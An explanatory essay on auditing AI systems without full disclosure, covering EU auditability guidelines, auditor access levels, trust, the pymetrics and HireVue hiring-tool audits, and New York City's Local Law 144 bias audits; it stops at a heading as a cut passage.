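# Auditing AI systems without full disclosure, and what audit reports do for trust

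## What it means for an AI system to be auditable

An AI system is auditable when people other than its builders can assess its algorithm, data and design process, even if the public never sees them. For example, a bank that scores loan applications with a machine-learning model may want to keep the model confidential because rivals could copy it, applicants could game it, and the training data describe real customers. But rejected applicants have reason to doubt the bank's claim that the model is fair. An audit is one way to address this doubt without publishing the model. An outsider examines the confidential material and reports a conclusion to people who will never see that material, much as accountants have long done with company books.

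The European Union's definition comes from the High-Level Expert Group on AI, an independent group that the European Commission set up in June 2018. The group's April 2019 ethics guidelines list seven requirements for "trustworthy AI" and place auditability under the last, accountability. According to the Commission's summary page, *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), auditability "enables the assessment of algorithms, data and design processes" and matters most in critical applications. A fuller version of the passage, which PANELFIT's *Ethical principles* reproduces with light rewording, adds that systems affecting fundamental rights should be open to independent audit, though this does not necessarily mean that information about business models and intellectual property must always be openly available. Evaluation by internal and external auditors, and the availability of their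 reports, "can contribute to the trustworthiness of the technology".

That last claim is a hypothesis about reports, and the passage offers no evidence for it. It could be true in two ways. A bank that expects outsiders to read about its model may fix the model first, so the prospect of a report improves it. Or the model may stay the same while readers learn from the report how good it is. Researchers could test the first idea by looking at what companies do after an audit, and the second by looking at how readers respond to the report.

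In July 2020, AI HLEG turned its requirements into a checklist, *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)*. Its two questions on auditability are whether the organisation has set up mechanisms that make an audit easier, such as a traceable development process, records of where the training data came from, and logs of what the system does, and whether independent third parties can audit the system. Organisations answer the questions themselves, so a bank can tick both boxes without anyone else checking its answers. In its disclaimer, the group gives no guarantee that a system assessed this way meets the seven requirements.

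### Auditability, audits, transparency and explanation

The AI HLEG glossary defines an audit as an independent examination of some required properties of an entity, which may be a company, a product or a piece of software. Auditability is a property of the entity itself, so a bank's model can be auditable even if no one ever audits it. A bank can also invite auditors in but leave them little to examine because it kept no logs.

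*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) distinguishes auditability from transparency and explainability. Transparency is the availability of information about a system's design, data and use, as when the bank publishes its scoring formula. Explainability means making the system's workings understandable to people, as when the bank tells an applicant that it refused her a loan because of her short credit history. Auditability is the capacity of a system, and of the processes behind it, to undergo systematic and independent evaluation against set standards. It requires neither transparency nor explainability, so a model that nobody can explain in plain words may still be auditable. The Expert Group relied on this distinction in its checklist, which includes auditability and traceability among the measures that may be needed when a "black box" model yields no explanation. Verma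 and colleagues note that transparency and explainability still help an auditor.

The Guidelines are not quite consistent about business models. Under transparency, the European Commission summary states that "the data, system and AI business models should be transparent", but the accountability passage lets business models stay closed. The two passages are compatible if "transparent" can mean transparent to an auditor. That reading also has practical support. *A Point of View*, an essay on trust and trustworthiness, points out that making information public guarantees little, since many people will not find it, will find it obscure, or will be unable to tell whether to believe it.

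An audit also differs from an official inspection. In a checklist for AI audits, the EDPB (2024), the board of the EU's data-protection authorities, notes that an authority may inspect to gather evidence of an infringement, and that the authority's remit covers the processing of personal data, not the technology itself. An auditor can ask broader questions but usually has no power to punish.

### The three things an auditor examines

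The bank's algorithm consists of the scoring model and the rules around it, such as the cut-off below which the bank refuses a loan. Suppose an applicant disputes a refusal from March, and the bank has retrained the model twice since then. The auditor needs the March version of the model, the data it received about this applicant, the score it produced and the cut-off then in force. The auditor can then rerun that version and check whether it produces the same score. Several questions in the AI HLEG checklist cover whether the organisation can trace which data and which model or rules led to a decision, and whether it logs its decisions. If the bank overwrote the March version, an auditor cannot recover it, which is why the group advised building in traceability and logging from the early design phase.

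To examine the data, the auditor needs records of which years the past loans come from, who bought or collected the data, how the bank defined a default, and what is missing. A well-known gap in loan data is that applicants whom the bank turned away never got the chance to repay, so the model learns nothing from them directly. The handbook entry *Auditing AI* mentions datasheets for datasets, a proposed standard form for such records, which help an auditor check whether the training data suit the system's task and spot biases in the data. In practice the records are often poor. Verma and colleagues report that developers tend to regard documentation as slow and optional, and that the gaps are especially bad in datasets from outside vendors.

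The design process is the least obvious of the three objects, but it includes some of the most important facts about a model. The bank must decide what "fair" means. It could approve equal shares of men and women, or equal shares of the men and women who would repay. Michele Loi, an ethicist at the University of Zurich, observed in *'Trustworthy AI' is not an appropriate framework*, which the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch published in response to the draft Guidelines, that mathematicians have proved that criteria of this kind conflict, since enforcing both comes at the expense of predictions that are equally likely to be correct for each group. Someone at the bank therefore made a choice, and the auditor has to look in minutes, test results and sign-offs to find out who made it and what else they considered, because the model's parameters will not show this. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage,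 Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for audits of the most advanced AI companies, lists records that would also help here, including approval emails, escalation threads, decision logs, board minutes and signed statements from management. It adds staff interviews, because a written procedure is weak evidence of what people do when they are busy.

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, makes much of this a legal duty for "high-risk" systems, including those that score individuals' creditworthiness. According to Verma and colleagues, the Act requires technical documentation and logs (Articles 11, 12 and 18), risk management (Article 9) and data governance (Article 10). These duties roughly cover the three objects, but they do not make the records public or by themselves require an outside audit. In certain cases a notified body, an independent organisation that a member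 state designates, checks whether a system conforms to the Act, but a provider of credit-scoring software assesses its own conformity.

The duties don't apply yet either. They were due in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, as the law firm Cooley reports. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the Act's requirements for the listed high-risk uses, including the bank's, now start on 2 December 2027. The requirements for high-risk AI inside products start on 2 August 2028. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, legislators wanted companies to have the technical standards and guidelines before the requirements started.

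### Who looks, and how far in

An organisation's own audit staff carry out an internal audit. A third-party auditor is not part of the auditee (the organisation under audit) or of any of its customers or suppliers. If the bank had bought its model from a software firm and examined it before signing, that would be a customer's check, which would help the bank but give applicants limited reassurance.

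Internal auditors see more than outside auditors and can act before a flawed model reaches anyone, but their audits are less credible. Verma and colleagues report that outsiders do not regard internal audits as independent, partly because practice varies between organisations and companies rarely share the results. Brundage and colleagues add that a developer may fail to foresee how its own system can go wrong, and that commercial pressure can push safety staff to narrow a review or sign off early. Outside auditors, by contrast, have trouble getting access.

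How far in is a matter of access. The usual terms come from software testing, and Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, add a fourth, "outside-the-box" access, for everything that surrounds the model. Applied to the bank, they look like this:

| Access | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can do with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black-box | Submits applications and sees the results | Run test sets; compare applications that differ in one detail |
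| Grey-box | Some internal information as well, such as the probabilities behind a result | Search for failures with better guidance |
| White-box | The model's full internals, with the ability to retrain it | Study how the model reaches a score; look for hidden behaviour |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, source code, documentation, internal test results | Check the data and the design process |

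In Casper and colleagues' scheme, an auditor with every parameter of the bank's model and nothing else has access to only one of the three objects, and cannot evaluate the training data or the method. Definitions of white-box access vary. Brundage and colleagues include training data, while *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) describes white-box access as covering the weights, training procedure and source code but typically not the training data. When an audit report mentions white-box access, a reader still has to find out whether the auditor saw the data.

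The two 2024 papers take mostly compatible positions on black-box access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats it as the minimum, because it yields concrete evidence about the specific system under audit. An auditor who reads only documents could get an accurate description of a model that the bank no longer uses. Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit, because results depend on which inputs the auditor thinks to try, a model can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination and still reason in a biased way, and a developer who knows the test cases can patch those answers without fixing the underlying fault. The first paper also treats black-box results as guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice, but this holds only if the auditor queries the same version that customers use.

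A developer can give auditors deep access without handing over the model. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which auditors can run any analysis on a model but cannot copy its parameters. Secure rooms and legal agreements can offer similar protection. Brundage and colleagues point to company mergers, where a "clean team" studies a firm's confidential information in isolation from anyone who could exploit it.

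### What the auditor concludes, and who reads it

Access and effort limit what an auditor may claim. The assurance level is how much confidence the auditor has in a conclusion. Financial auditors distinguish "limited" from "reasonable" assurance, and Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of four levels for frontier AI companies. At the bank, an auditor who spent two weeks submitting test applications might write that the results showed no sign of discrimination. An auditor who re-ran a sample of past decisions and checked the records behind them could go further and state that the bank applied its approved model as its policy described. Outsiders can easily mistake the first conclusion for the second. Accountants use the term "expectations gap" for the difference between what the public thinks an audit guarantees and the narrower job auditors do.

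Most readers will see only part of an audit report. Brundage and colleagues recommend following other industries by giving the full text to the company's board and relevant executives, and in some cases to regulators. Other staff and government bodies could get a lightly redacted version. The public would get a summary of the scope, assurance level and conclusions, with the auditor's attestation that the summary is fair. An arbitrator or standards body would settle disputes over redaction. The full report should also list what the auditor left out and why, including any refusal of access.

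The Expert Group's hypothesis depends heavily on these tiers. "Availability" of a report could mean that a supervisor has it on file or that a rejected applicant can read it. The supervisor can order changes. An applicant who sees only a public summary learns what the auditor concluded and has to trust the reasoning without seeing it.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Trustworthiness is whether the bank and its model deserve to be relied on for a given purpose, while trust is whether people do rely on them or say they would. The philosopher Onora O'Neill has objected to the common aim of increasing trust. "Nobody sensible simply wants more trust", she wrote in *How to trust intelligently* (2013), arguing that people want to trust those who deserve it and mistrust those who do not. In her view, trust is well placed when it concerns matters in which the other party is reliable, competent and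 honest. Her talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?* gives the example of people who trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff too much and handed him their savings.

Calibrated trust rises and falls with trustworthiness, and it is a harder goal for an audit than reassurance. The Gresham College lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?* argues that audit bears on trust only because, when done well, it can reveal trustworthiness and untrustworthiness, giving people reasons to grant or refuse trust. A sound audit report on a bad loan model, for example, ought to lower the public's confidence in that model. If a clean report and a damning one reassured readers equally, the audits would have failed, even if average trust rose. How readers actually respond is a question for experiments.

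Loi had a more basic complaint about the Expert Group's language. The draft did not make clear who was to trust whom, or whether it was the software or the people behind it that should be trustworthy. It also seemed to rest on a misunderstanding of trust. On one common account, trusting someone means being willing to rely on them without being able, or even needing, to check on them. By that definition, it looks confused to require logs, traceability and audits for the sake of trust, because people who can check don't need to trust.

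O'Neill's criteria help with the first part. A scoring model can be reliable, but honesty applies to the people who built it and describe it, so a sensible audit covers the bank's conduct as well as its software. The best reply to the second part is in Loi's own text. Most people lack the skill and time to assess an AI system and can only hope to trust it, and their trust "is only well placed" if a more competent and sceptical minority can assess whether it is justified. This answers the charge of confusion, because the applicant can rely on the system without checking it when somebody else can check. Loi warned against leaning on experts entirely, though, since some unfair outcomes are hard to predict from the system and its data and appear only once the system is in use.

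Relying on an auditor also moves the problem of trust from the bank to the auditor. The question of who guards the guardians has no complete answer, according to a lecture on trust hosted by the University of Cambridge: "trust is needed precisely because all guarantees are incomplete". An applicant who relies on the auditor's word instead of the bank's needs to know who paid the auditor and what the bank let the auditor see.

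## Pymetrics: a source-code audit under a confidentiality agreement

In 2020 the hiring-software company pymetrics let four computer scientists from Northeastern University read the source code of its candidate-screening tool. The researchers published their results with the contract and budget, so anyone can check who paid them and what they saw. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues suggested in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021) that this might be the first publicly documented fairness audit in which a private company cooperated with outside investigators, and they offered it as a model for others.

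Employers used pymetrics to screen applicants before interviews. Applicants played twelve short online games derived from psychological studies. To build a model for a job, pymetrics had 50 to 100 of the employer's high-performing staff play the same games, then trained the model to distinguish their play from that of a comparison group in its database. The model sorted applicants into "highly recommended", "recommended" and "not recommended".

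A model that selects people who resemble the current staff may well reproduce the staff's racial and gender make-up. Pymetrics promised that every model it released would satisfy the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US employment regulation. Under this rule, the lowest selection rate for any group divided by the highest (the impact ratio) should be at least 0.8. If a model recommends 50% of men, for example, it should recommend at least 40% of women. Before releasing a model, pymetrics checked this on a "bias group", typically more than 10,000 past players who had stated their gender and race. The auditors had to check whether the company kept its promise.

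### The terms

Pymetrics and Northeastern University agreed on the scope before the work began. Pymetrics paid $104,465 in three instalments to the university, not to the auditors personally. The last instalment was due within 30 days of the project's end and the final report within 60, so the company was to pay before it learned the result. Auditors can be biased when the company they audit pays them, as happened with pollution audits in Gujarat. Wilson and the other auditors considered working for free, but thought this would set a precedent that shut out auditors without other income and exploited graduate students.

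The auditors received eight notebooks, files that combine code with its results. One was the blank template that pymetrics's data scientists start from. Six came from recent client projects. Pymetrics said it had picked five of these at random, and in the other the client had asked for extensive changes to the fairness check. The eighth was for a client's model and came with the data pymetrics had used to train and test it. The auditors spent most of their time on this notebook. They worked inside a virtual computer that pymetrics provided, so that code and data would not leak. Afterwards they watched a pymetrics data scientist build and release a model, to confirm that the company worked this way.

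Only the source code, data and internal manuals were confidential. Pymetrics had 30 days to review a publication and could have proprietary information removed, but it could not edit or block the findings. If the findings were bad, it could start fixing the problems and have the fixes mentioned. The company asked for one redaction, in the final report, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, which Wilson, Mislove and their fellow auditors wrote alone. In the public version, a notice replaces the section on how pymetrics trains its models and directs readers to a less detailed account in the 2021 paper. Four of that paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics, though according to a footnote the company did not alter the audit's methods or results.

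The auditors tried to protect their independence by keeping their tests secret from pymetrics, but the company knew about one of the main tests months ahead. An annex to the contract described experiments with training data from a group made up entirely, or 90%, of white men. The lead auditor, Christo Wilson, also signed an agreement not to work for a competitor. Wilson describes this in *Algorithm Audits* as a condition of seeing the code. The auditors published these documents so that people could trust their results, but they did not measure whether anyone did.

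### Five questions and how the auditors tested them

The auditors first asked whether the code carried out the fairness check as pymetrics described it. They read the code by hand and found that it calculated the impact ratio correctly for all seven groups that US regulators define, two by gender and five by race or ethnicity. This is strong evidence that pymetrics's standard process calculates the ratio correctly, because the company's projects share the same modules. The evidence doesn't extend to models customised for particular clients, which the auditors excluded from their conclusions.

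The auditors also checked whether the models used race or gender directly. They confirmed that the training data contained neither, nor any obvious stand-in such as a postcode. Pymetrics used demographic data only to check finished models.

To test whether the check could be bypassed, Wilson and colleagues imagined a dishonest client who wanted pymetrics to approve a biased model. Such a client might submit only white men as its model employees, or have one employee play the games 50 times and submit the results as those of 50 people. The auditors fed the system manipulated data of this kind, and no biased model got through unflagged. In some runs, the system stopped after failing to find a model that met the four-fifths rule. In others, it produced a model that complied despite the bad data.

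Safeguards against human error were weaker. Nothing in the software stopped a data scientist from skipping the fairness check and uploading a biased model. Pymetrics relied instead on a checklist of more than 100 questions, which one data scientist had to complete and another had to review. The auditors thought this gave "a reasonable level of assurance". They based that opinion on the design of the procedure and did not test whether the reviewers would catch a bad model.

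Last, the auditors looked for hidden assumptions in how pymetrics prepared its data. Players sometimes skip part of a game or lose their connection, and pymetrics filled each gap with the median value for all players. The auditors found that Black players tended to have more gaps and that groups played differently, so the median could misrepresent some groups. They took 8,120 players with complete records, deleted values at random and used seven methods to estimate them. The median was the least accurate. But when the auditors filled the gaps in the bias group with the other six methods and repeated the fairness check, pymetrics's model still passed, even at a stricter cut-off than the company used.

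The auditors trained new models on data that the other methods had filled in, but the two publications report the results differently. In their own report, Wilson and colleagues called one new model the "fairest" overall, although it recognised fewer high performers than the original (68%, against 75%). Another matched the original on fairness and recognised slightly more high performers. In the paper they wrote with pymetrics, they omitted these results for brevity and stated that no alternative outperformed the original in fairness or predictive performance. The differences are small and come from a single dataset, so they don't change the verdict, but the paper alone makes pymetrics's choice of method look better than the full report does.

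### What "passed" left open

The auditors were "comfortable stating that pymetrics passed the audit", subject to their stated limits. The largest was that they didn't examine whether the games predict job performance. A coin toss would satisfy the four-fifths rule because it would recommend about half of every group, but it wouldn't help an employer choose. Pymetrics did require its models to distinguish high performers from the comparison group, and the audited model did so moderately well. That measures how closely an applicant resembles current staff, but doesn't show that the people the model recommends go on to do better work. Pymetrics showed the auditors a confidential presentation of its own validation studies, and they urged the company to publish it. Wilson repeated the limit to the trade newsletter HR Brew for *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022).

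The report also could not show that the four-fifths rule was the right standard. The auditors had agreed in advance not to question the rule or the choice of groups, and not to test combined groups such as Black women. One argument for the rule is that regulators proposed it and employers have to answer to them. But job seekers may care more about whether the scores predict performance equally well for every group, which the rule does not measure. According to Wilson and colleagues, pymetrics was interested in combined groups but saw a legal risk, because regulators did not recognise those groups and choosing a less accurate model for the sake of those groups could give grounds for a dispute.

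Negotiating the scope in this way is practical because an auditor needs definite criteria to test against, and a company may refuse an audit that reopens its basic choices. But it also lets the company help set the criteria for its own audit. The auditors could establish that pymetrics did what it had promised, but the report did not address whether it had promised enough. They also assumed that the company supplied the material in good faith. *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, a Brookings policy paper by Alex Engler that compares early hiring audits, advises auditors generally not to make that assumption.

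Later evidence suggests how much the audit's scope mattered. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) analysed about 4.2 million real applications that pymetrics's models scored between December 2018 and December 2022. When they pooled all the applications, every racial group cleared the four-fifths threshold. When they analysed each position separately, as they argue US guidelines intend, 10.62% of positions showed a statistically significant shortfall for Black applicants. About a quarter of Black applicants' applications went to those positions.

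These results are consistent with the audit, which covered the check that pymetrics ran on a bias group of past players before releasing a model. Applicants for a particular job can differ from that group, and the auditors had warned that they could not establish whether it was representative. They were partly reassured by pymetrics's statement that it re-tested models every year on real applicants and replaced any that failed. The work plan included a walk-through of this annual review, but the auditors listed the review among the things they did not audit. In hindsight, it was probably the most important safeguard to check. Bommasani and colleagues do not establish that any employer broke the law, and, like the auditors, they had no independent measure of whether the models picked good employees.

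Pymetrics had supplied this data voluntarily, on terms much like those of 2020: a 30-day review, removal of confidential information and no veto. Harver, a competitor, has owned Pymetrics since 2022. It did not respond to a request for comment from Lichtenberg (2026) for *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their findings will discourage other vendors from sharing data.

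It is not clear that the cooperative model has caught on either. Wilson's page of collaborative audits lists only pymetrics. The company's later audits, done for New York City's law on hiring tools, took a different form. In BABL AI's *Bias Audit for New York City Local Law 144* (2023), the lead auditor's task was to give an opinion on the company's own assertions about its bias testing.

### HireVue: a narrower audit and a broader claim

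HireVue sells video interviews and software that scores them. In the same year, it commissioned an audit from O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), mathematician Cathy O'Neil's consultancy. According to ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020), the audit covered one use case, ready-made assessments for candidates early in their careers, and not HireVue's custom assessments, which might predict sales or job performance. The software scored recorded answers and games on eight qualities, such as adaptability, then ranked the candidates. HireVue chose the use case, though ORCAA had encouraged it to pick a challenging one.

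ORCAA read documents and interviewed HireVue's staff, a client, a fairness researcher and groups representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates about how the system could fail them. It concluded that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". According to Brookings, ORCAA based this conclusion on HireVue's documentation and did not independently analyse the company's data or directly evaluate its models.

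The audit did lead to at least one reported change. HireVue's software set aside about 5% of videos for a human to score because they contained too little speech. An analysis prompted by the audit found that this rate differed between ethnic groups, largely because of very short answers such as "I don't know". HireVue started scoring those answers by algorithm, which reportedly eliminated the difference. ORCAA relied on HireVue's own account of the status of this and the other fixes.

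HireVue let the public download the report on condition that they did not share it. A critic whose article Low (2021) reposted complained that they could not quote the relevant passages because of this condition. The critic also accused HireVue of using a partial quotation to suggest that ORCAA had cleared all its assessments, and Brookings also accused the company of misrepresenting the audit.

The documents support the charge. In its press release, HireVue (2021) called the audited case "a representative use case", but ORCAA had written that it was "not necessarily common or representative". When quoting ORCAA's main finding, HireVue also changed "The assessments", meaning those in the audit, to "[HireVue] assessments". *Industry leadership*, a longer HireVue post, includes the company's name in the quotation without the brackets.

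Neither HireVue nor ORCAA seems to have answered the charge directly. In the longer post, HireVue stressed the work done by its staff and outside participants, and listed improvements still to make. Its chief executive, Kevin Parker, told Fortune that the company was "always looking for bias in the data that goes into the model" (*HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit*, 2021). ORCAA had set out the limits of its work in the report itself, and credited HireVue for volunteering when most companies do not. But ORCAA's own announcement, *ORCAA's audit of HireVue is live* (Appel, 2021), sent readers to HireVue for the report, so HireVue controlled who could read those limits.

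The press release also announced that HireVue was ending facial analysis, the practice for which it had drawn the most criticism. The privacy group EPIC had already complained to US regulators about it, as EPIC's *Consumer Cases* recounts. ORCAA recorded that HireVue had begun phasing out visual features before the audit started, so the audit should not be credited with ending the practice.

Brookings attributed the contrast between the two audits partly to money, since the Northeastern researchers had other income and ORCAA depended on clients, but two cases are too few to establish that. It also attributed the contrast to the lack of an accepted standard for what an algorithmic audit must include. Under a clear standard, it suggested, ORCAA's work for HireVue might count only as a case study or a review.

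## New York City's published bias audits of hiring tools

Pymetrics and HireVue volunteered for their audits and helped set the scope. New York City's Local Law 144 was meant to give companies less control. It requires a yearly bias audit of certain hiring tools, specifies the main calculation and makes employers post the results online. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes New York as the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. The city passed the law in 2021 and began enforcing it on 5 July 2023.

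### Who has to do what

The law covers "automated employment decision tools", meaning software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to help employers decide whom to hire or promote. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (2023), which enforces the law, explains in its FAQ *Automated Employment Decision Tools* that screening counts as an employment decision, so the law can apply to a tool that only sorts applications. It doesn't apply to one that searches a CV bank for people to invite to apply. The job must also have a link to the city, usually an office there.

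The tool must also "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, it does so if the employer relies on its score or ranking alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. Wright and colleagues point out that two employers can use identical software and have different duties, because only one of them gives the score the most weight. Each employer decides for itself whether its use of the tool meets this standard.

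An employer covered by the law must have had the tool independently audited within the past year and must publish a summary of the audit. The employer is responsible for this even if it rents the tool from a vendor, though the vendor may arrange the audit. The auditor cannot work for the employer or the vendor, have a financial interest in either, or have helped to build or use the tool. The city does not approve auditors, and the employer or vendor chooses its own.

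Ten business days before using the tool, the employer must also tell candidates who live in the city that it will use the tool and which qualifications or characteristics the tool assesses. A general notice on the careers page is enough. The notice must explain how to request an accommodation under other laws, such as those on disability. Unless one of those laws applies, the employer doesn't have to offer a human review instead, so a candidate may be able to avoid the tool only by not applying.

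Local Law 144 sets fines of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day for missing audits and notices. The department states that the law requires no specific action in response to an audit's results. An employer could publish figures showing that its tool selects women at half the rate of men and keep using the tool without violating that law, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

### Calculating an impact ratio

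The city's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023) requires auditors to calculate a selection rate, the share of applicants whom the tool moves forward, for each sex and race category. Auditors then divide each category's rate by the rate of the most selected category to get its impact ratio. If 400 men and 300 women apply for a job and the tool selects 200 of the men (50%) and 120 of the women (40%), the impact ratio is 0.80 for women (40% divided by 50%) and 1 for men.

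For tools that only give scores, the auditor calculates each group's scoring rate, the share of the group that scores above the median for the whole sample, and divides it by the highest group's rate. Auditors must also report ratios for combined groups such as Black women, which the pymetrics auditors had agreed to leave out.

A ratio of 0.80 just meets the four-fifths rule that pymetrics had promised to satisfy. If the tool had selected one fewer woman, the ratio would have been 0.79. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, but employers and their lawyers compare the published ratios with this rule of thumb.

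### How a ratio can change or disappear

An auditor may pool data from several employers that use the same tool, even if they hire for different kinds of job. An employer can rely on the pooled result if it contributed data or is using the tool for the first time. In this example, a second employer with even-handed results joins the first:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women |
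| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First employer | 200 of 400 (50%) | 120 of 300 (40%) | 0.80 |
| Second employer | 300 of 600 (50%) | 350 of 700 (50%) | 1.00 |
| Pooled | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 470 of 1,000 (47%) | 0.94 |

Even if the first employer had selected only 90 women, for a ratio of 0.60, the pooled ratio would be 0.88, and both employers could post it. The later study of pymetrics's real applications showed the same effect on a large scale. Pooling can also create a gap that no employer has. If two employers each select men and women at the same rate, but most of the women apply to the more selective one, the pooled rate for women will be lower than the rate for men.

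In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues looked for signs of pooling and other problems in every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They spent hundreds of hours searching and collected 116 audits in 44 reports. Readers often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the report. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted reports on HireVue tools that seemed to include results from the same underlying analyses. Pooling might explain this, but Gerchick and colleagues couldn't confirm it.

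Missing demographic data is a more common problem. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not stated their race or sex, and in several these applicants far outnumbered the rest. The city forbids auditors to guess these details, so they leave such applicants out of the ratios and report how many there were. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much the missing data could change the selection rates. Suppose a tool selected *s* out of *n* women, and another *x* applicants did not state their sex. If all *x* were women, the true selection rate for women would lie between *s*/(*n* + *x*), if the tool rejected them all, and (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*), if it selected them all.

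Suppose the first employer above had another 100 applicants who did not state their sex. The selection rate for women could then be anywhere from 120 out of 400 (30%) to 220 out of 400 (55%), and its ratio to the men's 50% anywhere from 0.60 to 1.10. When Gerchick and colleagues applied this method to the published audits, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the applicants with missing data are unlikely all to belong to one group. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of race and sex as everyone else, the figure fell to 28%. That is probably the better guide, though people who decline to state their race may well differ from those who do.

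An auditor may leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, which among 700 applicants means 13 people or fewer. The rule has a sound statistical basis, because one selection can change a small group's impact ratio substantially. If the top group's selection rate is 50% and the tool selects 8 of 20 applicants from another group, that group's ratio is 0.80, but with 7 selected it is 0.70. However, the groups most often left out are Native Americans, Alaska Natives and Pacific Islanders. Wright and colleagues found that the reports in their sample omitted 20% of impact ratios because of the 2% rule.

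The median can also mislead, because employers rarely use it as the cutoff. Suppose 100 men and 100 women take a test, and 52 of the men and 48 of the women score above the median. The published ratio is 0.92. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, 15 men and 5 women, the ratio that matters to applicants is 0.33.

Finally, the auditor may use test data when there are too few real records. The city's only requirement for such data is that the summary explain where they came from. About 16% of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected used test data. Some of these used scores from a random-number generator, and others used data in which every group had the same selection rate. Such calculations follow the formula, but there is little reason to think they describe the tool.

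### What the summary leaves out

A published summary must give the date of the audit, the date the employer began using the tool, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each category, their selection or scoring rates and impact ratios, and the number of people with unknown demographics. This information about the tool's outputs is useful, and candidates rarely had any before the law. But an auditor can produce it from a spreadsheet of past decisions without examining the tool. The pymetrics auditors, by contrast, read the company's confidential code and published their conclusions.

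*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that the rules do not specify how the auditor should gain access to the algorithm, what further evidence to collect or how to interpret it. Gerchick and colleagues found that the reports typically didn't mention the auditor's access. According to Wright and colleagues, neither the employer nor its auditor usually has access to the vendor's training data or the tool's inner workings. So a standard summary covers the algorithm's results but tells readers almost nothing about the two other things an auditor might examine, the training data and the design process.

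Like the pymetrics audit, the city's required audit leaves out validity, meaning whether the scores predict job performance. One commenter on the draft rules, in the city's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools*, objected that fairness cannot "be boiled down to a simple impact ratio" and that the audits would probably be misleading unless they considered validity. The objection is strong, because even a tool that picked candidates by coin toss would score well. Still, the ratio is easy to calculate and compare, and a low one is a reason to investigate. The city set it as a minimum, and auditors can add other measures.

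Some companies claimed much more than the figures supported. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases". An auditor said tools had "passed" even where the audit lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool. The researchers also could not identify what job the employer used the tool for in 62% of the audits, and could not find the date of first use, which the law requires, in 86%.

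### Looking for audits at 391 employers

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for audits as a job seeker would. The researchers drew a random sample of 391 employers from a list mainly of companies that had hired recent Cornell graduates and the country's leading internship providers. After an hour of training, the students searched each employer's website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles for up to 30 minutes. They recorded anything that might be an audit report or a notice, and the researchers checked these records. Consumer Reports then emailed the employers to ask about anything missing and found two more reports.

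In total, 18 employers had posted an audit report and 13 a notice. Among the 267 advertising jobs in New York at the time, there were 14 reports and 12 notices. Only 11 employers had both. The students could not submit applications, so they would have missed any notice an employer sent privately. The sample also leans towards professional jobs.

Wright and colleagues list seven possible reasons for finding nothing from an employer. The employer may not use such a tool, may not know about the law, or may have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool. It may still be looking for an auditor, or may have an unfavourable audit that it prefers not to post. It may also have sent the notice by email or posted the documents somewhere obscure. Some of these are violations and some are not, and an outsider cannot tell which applies, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". The study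 therefore doesn't show that 95% of employers broke the law. Researchers can count the employers that complied but cannot calculate a rate of non-compliance, because outsiders don't know how many employers the law covers.

Of the 26 employers that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another employer had posted an audit under a long disclaimer arguing that its tool was not covered. One of those that replied had stopped using such tools for New York jobs to comply with the law, though it still used them elsewhere. That is some evidence that the prospect of a public report changes behaviour, but it doesn't show that applicants were treated more fairly, since the human reviewers who took over may be no less biased.

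Employers also have a reason to keep bad results private. A ratio below 0.8 on a public website could help a federal investigator or a rejected applicant's lawyer. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum fine under Local Law 144 at $547,500 a year and argue that a discrimination suit could cost far more. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in Wright and colleagues' sample were below 0.8, as one would expect if employers were hiding bad audits, though this doesn't prove that they were.

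In the larger collection, however, Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% of audits included at least one ratio below 0.8, always for a racial or combined group rather than for sex alone. The two results measure different things, since one audit can contain dozens of ratios, but the second shows that many employers and vendors publish figures that would concern a lawyer. It is unknown how many others withhold theirs.

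Wright and colleagues would narrow employers' discretion by covering any tool that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. They concede that the current test may encourage employers to rely less on software. Gerchick and colleagues would require employers to register a compliant audit with the city before using a tool, and would keep all the audits in one public place. The absence of an audit would then be more informative, if the city also checked which employers were using the tools.

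### The Comptroller's audit and the city's response

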